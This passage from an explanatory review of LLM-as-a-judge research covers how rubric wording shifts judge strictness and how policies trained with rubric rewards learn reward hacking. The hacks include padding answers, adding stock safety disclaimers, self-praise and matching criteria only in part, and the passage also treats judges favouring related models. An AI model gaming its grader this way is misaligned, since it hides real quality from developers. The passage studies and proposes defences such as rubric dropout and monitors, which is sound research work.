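| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Only one of the 516 changes went in the wrong direction. The wording clearly affected the judges' verdicts, but it is less clear that they changed their verdicts on the right records. People had labelled the records under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differed for only about 10% of the full dataset. Weng and colleagues oversampled records with differing labels, which made up half of their original sample of 300. If the 200 records had a similar mix, DeepSeek-V3.2 must also have changed its verdict on at least 41 records whose human label was the same under both standards.

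Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed some verdicts. Three people checked that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, in addition to those that changed when it simply repeated the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge, showed no such effect. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and notes from a review committee changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

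In Weng and colleagues' results, changing a rubric's wording from strict to lenient had several times the effect of rewording it without changing its meaning. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. But the results do show that a developer can accidentally alter a judge's pass rate while tidying up a rubric.

### Telling a judge to be strict

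Instructing a judge to be strict can have little effect. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested a Qwen judge on factual questions answered by two models. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the answer passed if this exceeded a threshold. With the standard prompt, the judge rejected 8.9% of one model's right answers and 11.2% of the other's. With a stricter prompt, which told it to answer yes only if an answer "is fully correct and you are certain of it", it rejected 10.4% and 12.6%, and still passed 68% and 76% of all answers. Changing the threshold controlled strictness much more effectively.

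This instruction may have had less effect than Weng and colleagues' wording because it didn't change the standard, whereas the safety policies changed which behaviour counted as a violation. An answer to a factual question is right or wrong, and asking for certainty doesn't help a judge that is confident in a mistake.

Longer prompts can have a larger effect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs, which were 96.5% accurate on average. Going from the basic prompt to the longest one lowered the "leniency rate" from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same. With accuracy this high, the rate is most plausibly the share of errors that are wrongful passes. If so, in 1,000 verdicts with 35 errors, wrongful passes would fall from about 28 to 18 and wrongful rejections would rise from about 7 to 17. If half the work were sound, the catch rate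 would rise by two percentage points, the sound-pass rate would fall by two, and J would not change.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a detailed rubric prompt with a request to score the answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o's average score was 0.21 to 0.98 points lower with the detailed prompt in all fifteen comparisons. Scores from JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for grading, hardly changed.

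The researchers also report that the penalty for irrelevant features, such as padding or needless references, stayed stable relative to clean answers, which would mean that the detailed prompt made GPT-4o stricter without making it more discerning. Their table is less consistent. With the detailed prompt, the score gap between a model trained on clean answers and one trained on answers with such features narrowed from 0.41 to 0.24 points on one set of questions and widened from 0.42 to 0.81 on another. The scores alone can't show which gap was closer to the truth.

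*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) used labelled sound and flawed work to test a different prompt change, adding an earlier round of checking and repairing work to the judge's context. In 15 combinations of model and wording, the judges became more willing to pass work but not detectably better at telling sound work from flawed. Yet the average of their sound-pass and catch rates rose in all 15, significantly in six, with gains of 1.2 and 2.6 points in two of these. The judges had been rejecting too much sound work, so a more lenient threshold improved their average. A strictness instruction could likewise help an over-lenient judge, but it would make an over-strict one worse.

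The evidence so far suggests that instructions to be strict, if they have any effect, mainly move the threshold. A developer can check a particular judge by comparing its J on a labelled sample with and without the instruction.

### Reference answers and score descriptions

A reference answer can help a judge tell good answers from bad ones because it gives the judge information it may lack. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which offers some of the most direct evidence on leniency, used a strong model to turn exams into rubrics and then had cheaper models do the grading. Without the rubric, scores were inflated and the judges disagreed more. When given the rubric, small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer included in the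 rubric.

This fits the explanation that judges are often lenient because they cannot check the work. With the official answer in the prompt, the judge no longer has to solve the problem. But even with reference answers, GPT-4 Turbo passed most of the overly vague answers in Thakur and colleagues' test. Exams are also a favourable case, since most exam questions have an agreed answer. For an essay or medical advice, many good answers may differ from the reference, and a judge that follows it closely could reject sound work.

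Li and colleagues recommend using a reference answer that deserves full marks, which improved scoring in their tests. Because adding one can change many scores, developers shouldn't compare scores from before and after they add it.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that removing either the criteria or the reference answer lowered the judge's agreement with people, and that removing the criteria lowered it more. Score descriptions seem to matter less, since describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five levels. The study measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions made the judge less lenient.

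Judges are also influenced by the numbers attached to the levels, not only by the meaning of the descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers without changing the descriptions, so that a low number could mean excellent work, and then converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores matched the originals no better than a plain repeat of the grading did, and every judge was affected to some degree. A judge that habitually gives high numbers may keep doing so to some extent whatever the numbers mean.

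Graded examples can help a judge apply a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five examples while it marked chemistry answers, balancing met and unmet verdicts to avoid biasing it toward either. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of its 819 verdicts, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. The gain is modest, and the researchers don't claim it is statistically reliable.

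### Criteria written for each question

A general rubric can't cover specific errors like the mistake about the Earth's distance from the Sun, so many developers write criteria for each question or have a model write them. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates new criteria for each pair of answers. A model lists the important differences between the two answers, then writes weighted criteria about those differences and scores the pair on each from −2 to 2. The weighted average determines which answer is better. The system did well on four benchmarks of agreement with known preferences, but its scores only compare one answer with another, so these results don't show how often it would pass flawed work.

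Criteria written by a model can also contain the judge's misunderstandings. A model with the misconception that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun may write a rubric that awards points for it. An official answer or an expert's review protects against this, but more detailed criteria from the same model do not.

The wording of a criterion may make a particular verdict more likely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple predictor trained only on the text of the criteria guessed judges' verdicts better than chance. This isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because some criteria are so easy that almost every answer meets them, and the predictor would beat chance even if the judge were perfect. To find criteria that a judge passes too readily, a developer has to compute the catch rate for each one separately, using answers known to fail it.

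## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

A rubric and a judge that work well on a fixed set of answers can still fail in training, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge wrongly credits.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

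A judge's scores contain both random noise and bias, which is consistent over- or undercrediting of features such as length or a flattering tone. Noise mostly averages out over many comparisons, but the policy can learn to exploit the bias. Researchers call this reward hacking when bias pushes the score up while true quality stays flat or falls.

A developer normally sees only the total score. To separate its parts, researchers have graded the same answers with better judges or added a bias of known size to the judge.

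### Weak and strong training judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, used better judges. The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each domain, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades never affected the reward.

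Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in its domain. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, so the measure is conservative.

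| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after 450 steps of medical training (21.4 before) | 27.7 | 31.6 |

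Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after real progress had stopped. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The starting rates don't show that the policy was already exploiting the judge. A noisy judge often changes its verdict on a borderline answer, and some of those changes will be new wrongful passes. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, even if wrongful passes don't increase. The reward curves are therefore important additional evidence, since the training judge's score and the panel's score moved together under the strong judge and diverged under the weak one.

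The comparison also shows that a test on fixed answers can understate the difference between two judges. On the untrained model's answers, wrongful passes made up 10.3% of the weak judge's medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge, so the weak judge's rates were two to four times as high. Over the training runs, the weak judge led to about seven times as many exploited criteria as the strong judge.

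HealthBench provides a partly independent check, because physicians wrote its rubrics and another model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its score peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and then fell to 27.7. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but by their figures the loss is about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

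A stronger judge clearly helped, but the amount of exploitation that remained is less certain. The researchers compared the models with medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, as close to the experts as the panel, so some of the criteria counted as exploited in its runs may be the panel's mistakes. Each setting also had only one training run.

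### How judges credit criteria that an answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 explained in one sentence why the judge had failed, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into types. One criterion from their data illustrates all three types. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented.

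In the most common type, which makes up 36.0% of cases, the judge gives credit for a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it. For example, the answer might say that plasma increases more than red cells but never mention dilution.

In another 34.6%, the judge treats something implied as if the answer had stated it. For example, an answer might say that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy because of changes in the blood, without specifying those changes. The judge fills in the missing detail and gives the answer credit for it.

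In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matches the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim. An answer might say that a pregnant woman's blood volume rises, which is true but doesn't compare plasma with red cells.

The grading prompt already included an instruction to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Splitting compound criteria into single claims might work better, but it would do little about the other two types.

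The mix of types hardly changed during training and was almost the same for both judges. The policy seems to have produced more and more material that came close to meeting the criteria, whereas in the collapse onto "Thought Process:" it found one phrase and repeated it. One weakness of the analysis is that GPT-5.4 was told in the prompt that the judge had been fooled and had only to explain why. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements in which it had taken a side.

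### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A judge that applied every criterion perfectly could still reward bad answers if the rubric left out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues collected answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the original model. The three panel models compared each pair of answers twice, first with the rubric and then without it.

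On the 432 questions where both comparisons had a majority winner, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model 86.3% of the time. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model 82.2% of the time. These figures come from the paper's table of counts, and its text gives 85.8% and 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also scored both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
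|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain. A model classified 12,956 criteria and found that those rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the answer to be correct, or to avoid a fault such as a made-up fact, carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add the same "see a doctor" advice to almost any answer.

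Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given question, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria and to contain more false claims. The policy made more claims, and some of the additional ones were wrong, but its error rate per claim may not have risen, because the proportion of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many presence criteria an answer met.

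The prompt given to the judges without the rubric affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. It described the five qualities, tied the factual score to the number of errors, and said that a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter answer with none. A longer answer therefore loses points even if its error rate is the same. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's style, and the researchers did not ask people to make the same comparison.

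The preference for the original model appeared in all four runs, though a stronger training judge reduced it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, where the overall score fell by only 0.24 points. They suggest that the effects were smaller because HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and avoiding faults. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges without a rubric did not see them, so the balance of those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in quality. Testing the explanation would require training on rubrics with more weight on faults. They leave that for later work and describe their evidence as correlational.

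### Adding a known bias to the judge

Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment in which they choose the bias, because comparing judges can't isolate one bias from the others. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades the answer against the rubric. A second copy checks whether the answer has a particular feature and, if so, adds 0.5 to the reward. The bonus is large, since the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. The rubric score without the bonus serves as the clean score, although the first copy presumably has biases of its own.

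The group trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. It tested four bonuses on each: for favoured words or stock phrases, warm closing remarks, self-praise and a fixed layout. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use warm closings on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench, perhaps because it produced such answers too rarely to find the bonus.

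The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature each passed a threshold. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

| Dataset | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing remarks | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Stock closing phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
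| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones had it, the ratio would be 0.25 / 0.11, or about 2.3. A ratio of 1 means no association.

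Features with higher ratios tended to start earlier. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training towards good answers also makes the features that tend to accompany them more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. When a feature mostly appears in bad answers, the rubric score discourages it, and the policy takes longer to learn that the feature brings a bonus.

The evidence is better for the second half of this explanation. The three features that the policy exploited earliest had ratios close to 1, so they had little association with quality. The clearest delay was for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers. Six runs also can't separate the effect of association from the effect of frequency. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the experiment with the "python" trigger, the damage depended on the trigger's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Warm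 closings may simply be more common than self-praise in medical answers.

Once exploitation began, most features gained at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, but the three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When told to produce that layout, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Models that learned to exploit an added bias performed worse than the model trained without one. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias. It reached only 44.4 with the bonus for stock phrases and 43.2 with the bonus for warm closings, and it fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. On a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the one trained without a bias scored 33.3, while the three that exploited a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3, with the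 self-praise model again the lowest. Self-praise was also the slowest bias to appear, so a short trial run could have missed it.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It is given the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The better version's estimate was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average, and each run cost about five cents. A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 fixed points raised no alert in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

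### Dropping criteria at random

A stronger training judge was the most effective remedy in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but it costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and changed the reward instead. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, only for checks every 20 steps.

Without any remedy, their results resembled Mahmoud and colleagues'. When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on the hard part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

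Yang and colleagues' idea is that a shortcut is easy to learn when the same criterion rewards it at every step. Their method, rubric dropout, works as follows:

1. For each question, remove a random share f of the criteria, such as 50%, but keep at least three.
2. Score all 16 answers in the group on the criteria that remain, dividing by their total weight.
3. Run GRPO as usual on these scores.
4. Draw a new random subset at the next training step, and use the full rubric for evaluation.

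All the answers in a group must be scored on the same subset of criteria, because otherwise one could score higher just because its criteria were easier. The training judge grades the full rubric in a single call, so dropping criteria requires no extra judge calls.

On average, dropout doesn't make a shortcut less profitable compared with honest improvement. If each criterion stays with probability 1 − f, every answer's expected lead over its group shrinks by the same factor, which GRPO's scaling largely removes. What changes is how much the lead varies:

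variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (weight × lead on that criterion)²

Suppose two answers are each 10 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of ten criteria. With f at 50%, both have an average lead of 5. The first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, so its standard deviation is 5, while the second's is about 1.6. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for answers that are better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

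The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent.

| Policy | Test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

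Dropout never lowered the average in these tests, and the 8B model's gains in science are substantial. The medical gains are less certain. Nearly every figure comes from one training run, but the researchers trained the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. The second run scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout, so the apparent 3-point gain may be due to chance.

Dropout rates from 20% to 50% all beat the baseline for the 8B medical model, while 60% did slightly worse, possibly because too little of the rubric remained. Yang and colleagues also tried a version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It scored 27.0, below the 28.2 without a remedy. They suspect that these are often the criteria the policy is learning to game.

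Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so when dropout removes one copy, another can keep rewarding the same shortcut. If three copies each have a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout instead groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model and domain. The largest gain was for the 4B medical model, but it again depends on which runs are compared. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout did better, by 26.2 to 25.1.

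None of this makes the training judge much better at telling met criteria from unmet ones. If we treat the stronger judge's verdicts as correct, the 8B medical results at step 600 imply that GPT-4o-mini caught 19% of unmet criteria without dropout and 21% with 50% dropout. Its J rose from about 0.14 to 0.15 in medicine and from 0.19 to 0.25 in science. The judge and its prompt were the same throughout, so any difference came from the answers.

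Dropout also raised models' best scores only slightly. The 8B medical model peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it. In science, the peaks were 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, both far above the later averages. Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak, and a developer who stopped training at the right moment could avoid most of that decline without dropout.

### Revising the rubric during training

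Dropout doesn't change the rubric's text, so it can't add a missing requirement. Other methods rewrite the criteria as the policy changes. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains models to write long research reports, using rubrics that evolve to cover new evidence and behaviour. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu keeps adding negative rules for exploits that appear in training. *MetaRubric* (2026) also uses the policy's answers to adapt the rubric.

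Changing the criteria too often creates a different problem, because the policy is then trained towards a goal that keeps changing. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps one set of criteria fixed and lets a model revise only a second set. The model's instructions include a warning that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well, and a direction to merge or delete overlapping criteria.

Negative rules address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but a person or model must first detect the exploit. The training judge must then apply the new rule, and a lenient judge may miss the fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins, as a complement to methods such as dropout.

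Developers can also reduce the number of verdicts that depend on a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can check, and for the rest it shows the judge only the context each criterion requires. The survey describes StitchCUDA, a system for writing graphics-processor code, which combines the rubric with a test of whether the code works, so code that meets the criteria only superficially earns no net reward.

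### Deciding when to stop

Under the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest point when training ended, so the developer could not tell from it when to stop. Checking every criterion with three frontier models would have shown the peak, but would have been expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge.

The method compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt. At each check, the researchers give the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measure how probable the policy finds those same answers in each condition:

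gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers are becoming more like the ones it writes when it can see the rubric.

Those answers are a useful target because the original model already did well with the rubric in its prompt. In medicine, the panel gave it 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without. In later checks of the weak-judge run, the score without the rubric never rose above 0.38. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, so the gap didn't close merely because the target got worse.

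In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap peaked, coming closest to zero, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy and at step 200 for the 14B policy. For the 32B policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Using the gap to decide when to stop training lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, a small improvement over the 0.45% to 1.81% lost when using the training reward.

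The signal also misses whatever the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

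## Having a different model do the grading

Replacing a weak training judge with a stronger one reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Developers can also choose a judge that differs from the policy. A judge that wrote none of the answers can't recognise and favour its own writing. Using a separate judge also breaks the feedback loop that can arise when a model trains on its own grades. The model may give higher marks to answers that show its usual habits, which makes those habits more common in the next round. GRPO cancels a bonus shared equally by every answer in a group, but not one that is larger for the answers most typical of the model.

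A separate judge can still be lenient with every model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers by Llama-3.1-70B, which comes from another company. Qwen passed 67% of the answers, but Llama chose the right option only 51% of the time when the same questions were multiple choice. A separate judge can also share a misconception with the model it grades and pass the resulting mistakes.

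### Degrees of separation

The judge is most closely related to the policy when both are the same model with the same weights. Models in the same family, such as two sizes of Llama 3, have different weights but usually share an architecture and much of their training data. Two models are related by inheritance if one learned from the other's outputs, even if different companies built them. The judge is least related to the policy when it comes from another developer and neither model learned from the other's outputs.

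Researchers define model families differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) puts a base Llama 3 model and its post-trained version in separate families, although the second was trained from the first, so its cross-family category includes some closely related models. Inheritance between models is also hard to rule out, because developers often don't disclose their training data.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favour models from their own family. Four judges, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own answers. Differences in how often judges picked their own family may partly reflect the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge picked its family 16 percentage points more often than the others, and the Yi judge picked its family no more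 often, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers a win rate of 49.7%, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. For each judge, text from its own model family was about twice as predictable per token as other text. Adjusting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability caused it. The judges were also unreliable, reversing 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which may hide some of the preference.

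### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge contests between the students. To measure favouritism, they compared the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the one it got from its rival's teacher:

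lead = (win rate from own teacher − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The leakage score is the average lead of the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, both students have a lead of 20%, and the leakage score is 20%. For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points.

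| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores come from pairs that include Gemini. Each score depends on how far the two judges disagree, so it can't show whether both favoured their own students or mainly Gemini did. GPT-4o and Llama may also have such similar preferences that neither student gained from having its teacher as judge.

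For the Mistral student models from the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the group then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Link between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
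| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance tests, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and another was then trained on the first model's answers. The judge's preference remained almost as strong through both rounds. The low score in the last row is harder to interpret because the judges there were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker. A judge that chooses nearly at random gives every student a win rate of about 50%, so its leakage score will be low even if it has a preference.

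Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of existing answers and the students trained on those choices. This setup is closer to AI feedback, since the students never saw the teachers' writing. Some leakage is natural here because the training is meant to teach the student what the judge prefers. But the leakage is a good reason not to also use the training judge as the reference judge.

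Removing names from the prompt wouldn't solve the problem. When Li, Sun and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing or worse. A small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but for Llama and Gemini only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

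Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. A developer who buys or downloads training data may therefore train a policy related to the judge without knowing it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Two models can have no known connection and still fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues measure this with multiple-choice questions:

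similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. By chance, both will be right on 64% of the questions and will pick the same wrong option on 1%, so chance agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A similarity of zero means the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply.

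Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without reference answers. Every judge passed more answers from models that were similar to it. The researchers controlled for accuracy, because better models deserve more passes and may also be more similar to a capable judge. The correlation between similarity and pass rate was then between 0.35 and 0.65, and significant for all nine judges. It was weaker for the largest Qwen judge (0.42) than for the smallest (0.60), but the two Gemma judges had the same correlation (0.65).

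Goel and colleagues compare judges that favor similar models to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, but a judge can give similar models higher scores without preferring them. Without a reference answer, it relies on its own beliefs, so it will pass wrong answers from any model that shares its mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B, a larger share than it passed from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model was right on only 41% of the multiple-choice questions. The researchers note that their evidence is correlational. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

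A later study by another team, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found a related pattern using different measures. It recorded how often 18 models failed together on questions that most others got right, and how often they chose the same wrong option. For three judges, including GPT-5, it then calculated how far the judge's precision (the share of passed answers that are really correct) on each model's answers fell below its overall precision. Both measures of shared failure correlated with this shortfall, at about 0.5 on law and business questions and 0.45 on mathematics.

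However, the shortfall is a doubtful measure of favouritism because precision depends on how often the author is right. The earlier judge with a sound-pass rate of 96% and a catch rate of 25% has a precision of 84% for an author that is right 80% of the time and 56% for one that is right half the time, even though it treats both alike. Weak authors also make more mistakes that a judge could share. The correlations Kuai and colleagues report don't adjust for this, so their study supports the earlier result less strongly than it appears to.

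Graders from other developers may also become less independent as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study that reached the same conclusion with more than 350 models.

### Independence against competence

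An unrelated judge may miss more flaws than a related one that is better at the task. In Pombal and colleagues' code test, Gemma 3 27B missed a larger share of unrelated models' failures than GPT-5 missed of its own. A developer training GPT-5 would gain nothing by using Gemma as the judge, unless GPT-5's failures were unusually easy for Gemma to catch.

Low self-preference can be a sign that a model is a poor judge. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models judge pairs of answers to 100 ordinary requests. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored the answers beforehand. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. To measure self-preference, they calculated how often a judge picked its own answer whichever answer came first, then subtracted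 how often it picked a preselected answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

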